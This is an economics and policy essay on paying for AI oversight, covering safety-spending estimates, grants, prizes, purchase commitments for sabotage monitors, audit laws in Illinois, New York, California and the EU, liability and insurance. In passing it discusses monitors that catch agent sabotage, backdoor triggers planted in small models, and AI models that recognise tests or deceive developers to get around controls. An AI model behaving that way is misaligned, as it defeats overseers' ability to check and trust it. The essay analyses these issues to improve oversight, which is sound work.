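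All of this describes what a well-run society would choose. Jones sets aside whether markets would make the same choices, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a planner who weighs everyone's safety. Developers racing for a prize do not behave like that planner, so people may want more oversight as they get richer without anyone supplying it.

### What reducing AI risk might be worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, puts numbers on AI in particular. The best level of spending satisfies

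safety spending/consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more. Jones first assumes deliberately low figures, an effectiveness of 0.01 and a 1% risk of extinction. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 times average annual consumption. Multiplying 0.01, 1% and 180 gives 1.8%.

The full calculation gives much larger amounts. In the main case, Jones assumes that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in about ten years, that unlimited spending could halve this risk, and that spending one year's GDP would cut it by a quarter. Under these assumptions, he finds that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing the risk every year for a decade, which would lower it from 1% to 0.67%.

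| Change to the main case | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the main assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations, but it was zero in a third of them.

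Those zeros show how much the result depends on two unknowns, the size of the risk and how effectively spending reduces it. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar spent in the main case buys about three dollars' worth of safety. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, that dollar would buy only 30 cents' worth, and spending nothing would be best. Spending nothing would also be best if spending were a fifth as effective as Jones assumes. The value of a life is a smaller source of uncertainty, because economists have measured it many times and their estimates differ by less than a factor of ten. By contrast, there is no evidence on how much a billion dollars of AI safety research reduces extinction risk.

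In an interview, Jones called the right amount "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson (2026)). One per cent of American GDP is over $310 billion a year, more than 170 times what philanthropists expect to give in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* points out that organizations need time to hire and plan, so it may not be possible to spend $310 billion well next year. Jones's figure covers anything that lowers the risk, including slower development, so oversight tools would be only part of it.

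### Paying for effort or for results

A funder can support research in advance through grants, tax credits or free computing (push funding), or promise to pay for a result once someone delivers it, through prizes or purchase commitments (pull funding). A rule that sets minimum safety spending makes the developer pay instead.

Suppose a team needs $1 million to try to build a better monitor and has a 20% chance of success. A funder that gives grants to five such teams spends $5 million and can expect one monitor. A prize has to be at least $5 million to give a team a financial reason to try. The funder's expected cost is about the same, but the team bears the risk of failure. If the team has to raise the money from investors who want 15% a year, and the work takes three years, the prize has to be about $7.6 million.

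The extra cost of a prize can be worthwhile if the funder can't tell good teams from bad ones. A team with only a 2% chance of success would take a $1 million grant, but it wouldn't spend its own $1 million for the same chance of winning $8 million.

Tax credits leave the choice of project to the company, so they favour tools that are already close to profitable. If a $1 million project would earn the company $800,000, a credit of just over 20% makes it profitable. A tool that costs the same but mainly protects strangers might earn the company $100,000, so the credit would have to exceed 90%. A nonprofit that owes no tax gets nothing unless the government pays the credit in cash.

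| Instrument | What the money pays for | Who loses if the research fails | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Planned work | Funder | Promise too much, or rename work already under way |
| Tax credit | Research spending that qualifies | Company and taxpayers | Label ordinary development as oversight |
| Prize | A result | Researchers and their investors | Build something that passes the test and does little else |
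| Purchase commitment | A product that meets a specification and finds users | Researchers and their investors | Lobby for an easy specification |
| Free computing or model access | Something researchers need | Researchers, who lose their time, and the provider | Use it for other work, or grant it only to friendly researchers |
| Required spending share | The developer's own research | Developer | Relabel spending, or spend on useless work |

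### Two grant programmes

The Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, has more than £27 million ($34 million) and typically gives each project between £50,000 and £1 million, according to Business Today. Some projects also receive computing resources and expert advice. The projects cover fields as different as cryptography, economics and cognitive science, which makes sense when nobody knows which approach will work. Even £1 million buys very little computing by frontier AI standards, so the fund suits theory and small experiments better than tests on the largest models.

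OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, more than a fifth of the fund's total, and says it has no influence over which projects the fund selects. As long as that remains the case, the arrangement is useful to OpenAI's critics as well as to OpenAI. A developer that doubts one of its own safety methods may be reluctant to pay its staff to prove the method wrong, but an outside team doesn't have that reason to hold back.

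Coefficient Giving makes larger grants and usually finds the recipients itself. Its 226 public grants for AI safety in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million. One recent recipient is Sampura Research, a nonprofit founded by Rishub Jain, who used to work at Google DeepMind. Jain wants to build a "judge" that combines people and AI systems to spot unsafe behaviour, for example by asking a person when the AI is unsure. NDTV Profit reports that he first asked Coefficient Giving for a small sum for research expenses, and that it encouraged him to propose a more ambitious plan. Sampura has now raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged.

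Combining human and AI judges may not work. In a 2024 paper, Jain and his colleagues at DeepMind found that people and AI together did only modestly better than AI alone, and some of the team lost interest. Jain accepts that AI alone may be the best judge of AI. His plan includes a leaderboard comparing his hybrid system with human reviewers and AI-only judges, so the grant should produce useful evidence even if the hybrid does worse.

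A funder that picks its own grantees can act quickly, but its mistakes matter more. Coefficient Giving provided over 70% of the philanthropic money listed for 2025. If its staff underestimate a line of research, few others can afford to support it. Coefficient Giving is also encouraging grantees to budget more for computing and salaries. Better pay can attract people from other fields, but if the number of qualified researchers grows slowly, some of the money will only raise the pay of people who would have done the work anyway.

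### A purchase commitment for oversight tools

The best-known purchase commitment is for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major killer of young children in poor countries. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to help buy them. Manufacturers would receive $7 a dose at first, and in return would have to keep supplying poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. A vaccine qualified only if it covered the strains that caused at least 60% of serious cases in the target region, including three named strains. An independent committee decided which vaccines met the standard, and the donors paid only for doses that countries requested.

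The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that the programme had helped immunize more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. It is weaker evidence that purchase commitments encourage invention, because the first vaccines were already in late development when the donors made their pledge. The money mainly persuaded companies to build enough factories. Finkelstein's research on American vaccine policy likewise found a response in late-stage trials but none in early research.

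A commitment to buy an oversight tool would need an equally concrete specification. For a monitor of AI agents, it might require the monitor to

- catch at least 90% of attempts at sabotage in tests its maker has never seen
- raise a false alarm on no more than one harmless task in 10,000
- work on agents from at least three developers
- add no more than 10% to computing costs.

These figures are only illustrative, but a specification without a limit on false alarms would be useless. In the earlier example, a company's agents do 10,000 tasks a month and attempt something dangerous about once every ten months. A monitor with a false alarm rate of 1% would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real attempt, and staff would soon ignore it. A rate of one in 10,000 would reduce that to about ten false alarms per real attempt.

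The committee also needs enough tests. If a monitor catches 29 planted attempts out of 29, the committee can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of attempts like those. To show a rate of 99% with the same confidence, the monitor would have to catch 299 in a row. The committee would also need to keep writing new tests, because AI agents change far faster than bacteria do. This makes the commitment riskier for toolmakers, since a company might spend two years building a monitor for today's agents and then fail a test that uses newer ones.

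Paying per copy makes less sense for software than for vaccines, since an extra copy of a monitor costs almost nothing to make. The fund could instead pay for each million tasks that customers choose to monitor. Like the vaccine programme, this would have the advantage of paying nothing for a product nobody wants. Alternatively, the fund could buy the rights to a successful monitor and release it free. But a company may decline to run even a free monitor if it slows the company's agents and mainly protects other people. In that case, a purchase commitment would need a legal requirement to support it.

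### Small open models

Independent toolmakers need models to test their tools on. Developers can give them access to frontier models at little cost, but can also refuse, as Transluce's agreement with OpenAI shows. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a law requiring developers to release a small open "analog" of each frontier model, with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The developer would train the analog on the same data, partly by having it imitate the larger model, and publish it one to three months after the larger model's release.

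Upadhyay and colleagues at the AI company Martian estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, mostly for computing. That excludes staff time and the security review they want developers to do first, but even ten times as much would be trivial for a frontier developer. Regulators could fine a company that refused, or temporarily stop it from releasing new models.

The proposal works only if lessons from a small model apply to a large one. Oozeer and colleagues gave a model with half a billion parameters a hidden trigger that made it misbehave. They found an adjustment to the model's internal signals that removed the behaviour, then adapted it for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, where it reduced the misbehaviour from nearly 100% of cases to under 5%. Lee and colleagues transferred similar adjustments from models with 1 billion and 3 billion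 parameters to one with 8 billion.

These results are encouraging, but the larger models were at most eight times the size of the smaller ones, while a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. Oozeer's experiment also used planted misbehaviour, and a large model may develop dangerous tendencies that its small relative cannot. Analogs would therefore be most useful for developing methods cheaply, and someone would still have to check the methods on the full model. Open release would also help anyone who wanted to build on the developer's work, including competitors.

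### Required spending shares

In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and many colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on making AI safe and ethical. A third of OpenAI's reported research spending in the first half of 2025 would be about $2.2 billion, four times what the listed philanthropists gave in the whole year.

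A company's promise to devote a share of its resources is hard to verify. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new team working on the control of superhuman AI 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, to be used over four years. Because the promise covered only computing power already secured, it would shrink as a share of OpenAI's total as the company bought more computers. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received the promised amount, and OpenAI disbanded the team that year.

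Companies can also relabel what they already do. China offered a lower tax rate to companies that spent more than a certain share of their sales on research. Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu, Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Daniel Xu estimated in 2021 that about 24% of the research spending these companies reported was other expenses relabelled as research. They also found that the policy still increased real research, and that such thresholds work better than ordinary tax credits where relabelling is common.

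Relabelling would probably be a bigger problem in AI safety, because much of the research also makes models more capable. A regulator could require a share of computing time instead of money, since computers log what they run, but it would still have to decide which runs counted as safety research. A company could also meet the target with expensive experiments of little value, so a spending share makes most sense where the alternative is almost no safety research.

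### When grants replace private spending

Public money may pay for research that developers would have done themselves. If a government gives $10 million for better monitors and a developer responds by cutting its own monitoring research by $4 million, oversight spending rises by only $6 million. The developer can then spend the $4 million it saved on automation. In Tsoy's model, a small subsidy to the provider likewise mostly replaces private spending.

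Evidence on US government grants to small companies is mixed. Scott Wallsten found in 2000 that the grants replaced the companies' own research spending dollar for dollar. In 2017 Sabrina Howell compared companies that narrowly won grants from the Department of Energy with companies that narrowly missed out. A first grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of attracting venture capital, but later grants of $1 million had little effect. Howell's comparison is more convincing because the winners and losers were so similar. It suggests that a grant adds most when a team has an untested idea and no other source of money.

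Funders can reduce the risk of replacing developers' own spending by choosing work that developers have little reason to do. DeepMind had already shown limited interest in Jain's approach, so Coefficient Giving's money is unlikely to have replaced much of Google's. OpenAI says that outside teams can pursue ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap". The risk is greater for tools that developers need in order to sell their products or restart a paused training run, since they would probably pay for those anyway.

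Independence can also justify a grant that replaces some of a developer's own spending on oversight. If a grant moves an evaluation from a developer's staff to an outside group, total spending on oversight may not change, but the public may have better reason to trust the result.

### Donors with AI shares

Much of the philanthropic money may soon depend on the value of the companies that need overseeing. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. This projection covers every cause that newly rich donors might support.

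Some funders already have financial ties to AI developers. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth consists largely of its stake in OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, also took part in that round. Coefficient Giving has awarded a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

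If donors hold AI shares, they will have more money to fund oversight when AI companies do well, which is also when AI systems will probably become more powerful and more widely used. But a serious accident could cut share prices just when oversight was most needed. Suppose a donor owns $10 billion in AI shares and gives away 5% of her wealth each year. If the shares fall by 60%, her annual giving falls from $500 million to $200 million. If she had sold half of them before the fall and kept the cash, she would still give $350 million. Donors can also protect researchers by committing money for several years at a time.

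Selling shares would also reduce a conflict of interest. Donors who want safer AI may still hesitate to support research, or a campaign for stricter rules, that would make them much poorer. Evaluators might also hold back if they think their funder could object. There is no evidence that this has happened at Redwood, which found serious flaws in OpenAI's monitoring and published them. Still, an evaluator with several unrelated funders, including government, can more easily risk offending one of them.

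## Audit rules, liability and insurance

Grants and prizes help only the people who apply for them, but a legal duty can create demand for oversight tools even among companies that would rather not buy them. How much demand it creates depends on which companies the law covers, what they have to show, who checks it, and what they lose if they fail.

A law creates a market for better monitors if it requires companies to show that their monitors catch most attempts at sabotage. A company that only has to write a safety policy mainly needs lawyers. As of December 2026, American state laws mostly require policies, although Illinois will soon require outside checks on whether developers follow them.

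### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. It made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a broader move from self-reporting to verification.

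The audit rule covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. From January 1, 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps make weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

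The auditor reports on whether the developer has followed its framework and how good its internal controls are, but doesn't have to judge whether the framework would keep people safe. The law requires the framework to address ten subjects, including the risk that a model gets around oversight inside the company, but the developer decides how much to promise on each.

The wording of the promise therefore matters to toolmakers. OpenAI already had monitors before the Hugging Face break-in but didn't run them on the hacking tests. Under the Illinois law, such a gap would put a developer in violation if it had promised to monitor every internal test, but a developer that had promised to monitor "where appropriate" might pass its audit. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague, unless customers or regulators read the frameworks and object.

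The fines are small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. Anthropic took in an average of $1 million about every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026. If a thorough audit cost $5 million a year, a developer that weighed that cost only against one fine a year would skip the audit. Bad publicity and the threat of lawsuits will probably do more than the fines to make developers comply.

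The audits won't create a large market by themselves either. If ten developers each paid $5 million a year, auditors would earn $50 million. At the rate Finkelstein found for vaccine makers, auditors would spend about $2.5 million to $3 million of that on developing better methods. Developers might spend much more on preparing for the audits, and most of the demand for tools would come from that preparation.

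Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. This requirement could discourage monitoring, because a developer that monitors less will find fewer incidents to report. The annual audit partly corrects for this, since the framework has to cover how the developer identifies incidents.

The definition of an incident is narrow too. Nobody reported injuries or anything like $1 billion in damage from the Hugging Face break-in, so a similar event would have to be reported only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and the deception had materially increased catastrophic risk.

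### New York and California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it lets a new state office write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The thresholds and maximum fines match those in Illinois. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours and send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from their internal use of models, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A similar, earlier California law, SB 53, allows 15 days to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

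New York doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. Their frameworks must address evaluation by third parties, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, but can do so without promising much. The state's new office, DIGIT, will review the frameworks with help from a research centre at Binghamton University. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital, and will also evaluate advanced AI systems itself. Large developers pay towards the office's costs, according to BillTrack50. The state's attorney general set up a unit in November to enforce the RAISE Act, and has encouraged AI employees to report wrongdoing (Crowell & Moring, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026).

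A public evaluation centre could be a useful customer for toolmakers. It doesn't depend on developers for repeat business, and it needs tools that work on models from several companies. But $55 million is less than half of what investors put into Goodfire in February 2026, and the centre will need developers' cooperation to test unreleased models.

California took a different approach with two laws of September 9, 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. No company has to hire one under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A press release from the Office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, also calls the framework voluntary.

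The first version of the bill offered developers a much larger reward than the final law does. In April 2025, it would have protected them from civil lawsuits over harm caused by AI that a state-designated private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). A later draft, described in a California State Assembly analysis, added a commission that would have set minimum and advanced safety standards. The final law includes neither the immunity nor the commission. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, it treats an audit done to an identified standard as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

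California's other law, AB 1405, regulates auditors. From January 1, 2029, auditors must register before selling audits of compliance with state AI rules, and the state can remove auditors who break the rules. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the full text. Registration may help buyers find a competent auditor, but it doesn't require anyone to buy an audit.

### European powers over general-purpose models

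The European Union's AI Act requires more of developers than the American laws do and can cost them more. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any risks found. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

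The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a developer to reduce a serious risk or take a model off the market. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of just nine months' revenue would be about $1 billion, a thousand times the Illinois maximum for a first violation.

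The act leaves many details to a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Developers who sign it agree to use qualified outside evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator. The second exception makes training programmes for evaluators somewhat more valuable, because developers can't use it once there are enough suitable evaluators.

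| Law | What it requires of large developers | Who checks | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish and follow a framework, with a yearly audit | An auditor the developer hires | $1 million, then $3 million | Signed, with audits from 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a framework and send risk summaries | State office | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
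| California SB 813 | Nothing, since verification is voluntary | State-designated verifiers | None | Signed, with criteria due by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nothing, since its duties fall on auditors | State agency | Removal from the registry | Signed, with registration required from 2029 |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models and reduce systemic risks | European Commission | 3% of revenue or €15 million | Enforcement powers in force |

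### Voluntary promises

Developers have also made voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A company that breaks the accord faces embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no fine.

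Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised to embed outside evaluators, who can examine things a compliance audit may miss. Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, while an Illinois auditor could report that a developer ran every test it promised without assessing whether those tests were any good.

The auditor has stronger rights, though. Illinois developers must give the auditor everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit, while OpenAI can refuse Transluce's requests for more access. The Illinois audit must also cover internal use of models, although the developer can redact the published report.

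For a toolmaker, the main weakness of a pledge is that it may not last. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development, and OpenAI's pilot with Transluce lasts only six weeks. Few investors would fund a three-year project to build tools for a customer that can cancel partway through. Pledges are more useful as trial runs, because embedded evaluators can find out which tests are worth writing into law.

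### When a company pays its own auditor

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The law bans payments that depend on the audit's result and bars either party from having a financial interest in the other. If Anthropic still holds its shares in Goodfire, for example, it couldn't hire Goodfire as its auditor. But an auditor that hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to avoid upsetting its client.

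The best evidence on audit rules comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that auditors chosen and paid by industrial plants often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid these auditors more for accuracy.

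Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed. It does suggest that banning success fees, as Illinois does, leaves out the most promising reforms.

Random assignment would be harder for frontier AI, where few auditors are qualified and developers worry about exposing secrets. A state could still choose from a short list of approved auditors and charge developers the cost, much as New York charges them for its AI office. Another team could repeat some of the checks more easily if auditors used automated tests.

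California's AB 1405 bars auditors from assessing a system they designed or operated for the client, and from negotiating for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version would also have banned them from taking such a job for a year after the audit. The audit report must disclose gaps in the auditor's access, which should make it harder for a developer to get a clean report by limiting its cooperation.

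The ban on auditing one's own work would prevent a start-up that sells a monitor to OpenAI from auditing how well OpenAI's monitoring works, even if the start-up understood the system best. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of AB 1405's requirements if they follow their profession's rules. Large accounting firms may therefore win much of the business, though they would need to hire or contract technical experts.

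### Rules that go out of date

A detailed rule gives companies a clear reason to buy the method it names but little reason to buy anything better. Popp, who measured how energy patents respond to prices, also found this pattern in American coal plants. Before 1990, new plants had to install scrubbers that removed up to 90% of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke. Inventors made scrubbers cheaper but had no reason to make them remove more. After Congress let plants trade pollution permits, removing extra sulphur became worth money, and new inventions made scrubbers more effective.

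An AI law that required developers to test models against a fixed list of 100 attacks would create steady demand for those tests but almost no demand for ways to find new attacks. Illinois avoids this by letting developers set the test methods in their own frameworks, but this also lets them choose easy methods. Under SB 813, California's agency must review its criteria regularly as technology changes. A government could also accept any method that performs at least as well as the required one in a blind trial, so inventors wouldn't have to wait for the law to change.

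Companies can also pass a test without fixing the problem it is meant to detect. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize an official emissions test and run more cleanly until it was over. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the problem by measuring emissions on the road.

AI makes this harder to prevent because a model may recognize a test without anyone programming it to. Regulators can keep some tests secret, write new ones for each audit, and compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary use. These methods create demand for oversight research, but they cost more than a fixed checklist, so a developer paying for its own audit would probably prefer the checklist.

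### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield proposed a more ambitious answer in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). A government would set targets, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private companies to meet them. Every AI developer would have to buy regulation from one of these companies, which could set rules, inspect systems and punish violations.

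The private regulators would compete for developers' business. A regulator that found a cheaper way to detect dangerous behaviour could charge less or attract more clients, so it would have a reason to invest in oversight tools. The government would check the regulators' results and take away the licences of those that failed. To do this, the government would need to know whether AI systems were safe enough, but it would not need to know how to make them safe.

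Competition between regulators could also reward leniency. Suppose one regulator charges $10 million and usually finds faults that cost $50 million to fix, while another charges $8 million and finds hardly any. The developer saves about $52 million by choosing the lenient one. Clark and Hadfield rely on the government to stop this by measuring results.

Judging regulators by their clients' accident records works better for common accidents than for disasters. If a regulator's five clients each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, the government would expect to wait 200 years for one, so it couldn't tell a good regulator from a bad one by counting disasters. It would have to use indirect evidence, such as how many planted failures each regulator caught, and regulators would learn to do well on those measures.

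The 2025 version of SB 813 had much in common with this proposal, but certification would have been voluntary, and developers would have bought it to gain legal immunity. Immunity could have created a large market for certification, since protection from a billion-dollar lawsuit is worth paying for. But a certified developer would have had less reason to do more than the certificate required.

### What a company can lose in court

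Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, but only up to what the company has. If courts could always make developers pay in full, a developer would buy any monitor that cost less than the harm it prevented, and no regulator would need to know in advance which monitors work.

Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's expected liability is at most $10 million, because it can't pay more than it is worth. A monitor that halved the risk would be worth $500 million to society but only $5 million to the company, so the company wouldn't buy it for $50 million. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem".

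A larger company has more to lose from the same risk. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, shareholders would lose an expected $965 million, nearly the full expected harm. Victims might collect much less, because the company's value could collapse before a court divided what was left. Limited liability therefore weakens incentives most at smaller developers, or when a disaster could cause far more than $1 trillion of harm.

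Victims who sue for negligence must also usually show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The preamble to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses similar language, tying collective safety partly to developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks.

Courts can require precautions that most companies in an industry don't take. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their boats lacked working radios, which would have brought weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time. Once good AI monitors are cheap, a developer that runs agents without one might lose in court even if its rivals don't use monitors either.

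Developers have less reason to invent new precautions under a negligence rule than under strict liability. A court applying negligence is unlikely to blame a developer for not using a precaution that nobody has yet. Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm even if it was careful, so it keeps the savings from any invention that prevents accidents.

The Illinois audit law doesn't let private citizens sue over violations, but it doesn't affect their existing rights. A published audit that recorded a missing monitor could help a victim show carelessness. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), as introduced in February 2026, would reduce this legal risk by protecting developers from liability for critical harms if they published safety documents and didn't cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. In the example, a merely careless company's expected payment would fall from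 $10 million to zero, so it would have a strong incentive to publish documents and almost none to buy the monitor.

### Near misses and compulsory insurance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that when an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a disaster, courts should add punitive damages for the disaster risk the developer took. This would make the developer pay while it still had money.

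In the example, the company can't pay for $990 billion of the possible harm, or $990 million in expected harm. Suppose the same fault also has a 10% chance of causing a small accident that does $5 million of damage. Punitive damages of $9.9 billion for that accident would restore the full incentive, and the company could just about afford them. If the small accident had only a 5% chance, the punitive damages would need to be $19.8 billion, which the company couldn't pay. The proposal therefore works best when small accidents are much more common than disasters.

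American courts are unlikely to award such sums under current law. The punitive damages in the example are 1,980 times the actual harm, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above nine times the harm would be constitutional. At nine times the harm, they would be $45 million and add only $4.5 million to what the company expects to pay. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil wants to relax.

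Near-miss damages also have practical problems. A jury would have to estimate how likely a small accident was to become a disaster, and experts may disagree about that by a factor of a hundred. A developer facing a $9.9 billion penalty would have a strong reason to hide the accident, so the damages would need to come with strict reporting rules and protection for whistleblowers.

Governments could instead require developers to insure themselves. If the company in the example had to carry $50 billion of cover and the insurer charged exactly the expected payout, the premium would be $50 million a year, assuming the risk is annual. Adding the $10 million expected loss it would bear itself, the company would face $60 million of the $1 billion expected harm. A monitor that halved the risk would save it $30 million if the insurer cut the premium to match. If the insurer charged every developer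 the same premium, the monitor would save the company only $5 million, as before.

Nuclear power shows that compulsory insurance can cover larger losses than a single company could pay. American reactor operators must buy about $500 million of private insurance per site and contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more. Together these provide about $16 billion. Every operator pays for a serious accident at any plant, so each has a reason to watch the others. Operators also own a mutual insurer that covers damage to their plants and has used safety ratings from the industry's own inspectors to set premiums.

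Critics of the nuclear system point out that the law also caps operators' liability, which in effect subsidizes risks above the cap. A pool of $16 billion would cover less than 2% of the harm in the example. AI developers would also be more reluctant than nuclear operators to share information with each other, because they compete more directly.

In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz raise the general objection that insurers often lack the information or the incentive to make their customers safer. An insurer can protect itself more cheaply by raising prices or excluding a risk than by paying engineers to reduce it. Compulsory insurance could also keep small developers out of the market, though that may be a good thing if they are the least able to pay for harm.

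### Whether liability encourages safer inventions

Medical devices provide some evidence on how liability changes research. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied American states that limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. These limits were associated with fewer medical device patents, especially in fields where patients sue most often. Doctors who expect to be sued seem to want better devices, so reducing their liability reduced the demand for new ones.

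Galasso and Luo found the opposite for companies further up the supply chain. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) examines lawsuits around 1990 over faulty jaw and breast implants. After a manufacturer of jaw implants went bankrupt, some patients sued the chemical companies that had supplied the materials. Suppliers earned very little from implants compared with what a lawsuit could cost, and several stopped selling materials for them. Implant patents fell sharply relative to those for other devices.

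AI developers have most of the money and control in their industry, so making them liable would probably resemble the case of doctors and hospitals more than that of material suppliers. By contrast, a start-up that makes oversight tools might charge $70,000 a year for a monitor and face a $1 billion claim because the monitor missed an attack. A legislature that wanted more monitors might therefore limit their makers' liability, though a complete exemption would remove one reason to make the monitors work.

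Publicity alone can also redirect invention. In late 2009, news reports revealed that hospitals had given patients too much radiation during CT scans. Galasso and Luo, in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021), found that makers of radiation-based scanners then developed more dose-reducing technologies and launched more new products, compared with makers of other devices. This is probably the closest medical parallel to the monitoring work that followed the Hugging Face break-in. However, patients and hospitals cared about the dose they themselves faced, and a regulator could measure it.

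These studies don't show that more liability always produces more safety research. In a 1993 study of American manufacturers, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that research spending rose with liability costs up to a point, then fell when the costs became very high. AI developers' liability for harming outsiders is largely untested, so nobody knows whether more of it would raise or lower their research spending.

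### What insurers offer and exclude

Insurers began with risks that are easy to measure. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold cover for AI systems that perform worse than their makers promised. In 2025 the start-up Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, began covering companies against losses from chatbot errors. It assesses a model before insuring it and can pay if the model's accuracy later drops far enough. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits of whether the agents meet it.

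Other insurers have been withdrawing from AI coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion that applies to almost any claim connected with a company's use of AI. Insurers fear that one fault in a popular model could hurt thousands of customers at once. An insurer can manage ten thousand claims of $1 million each if they arrive over twenty years, but the same $10 billion in claims could ruin it if they arrived in a week.

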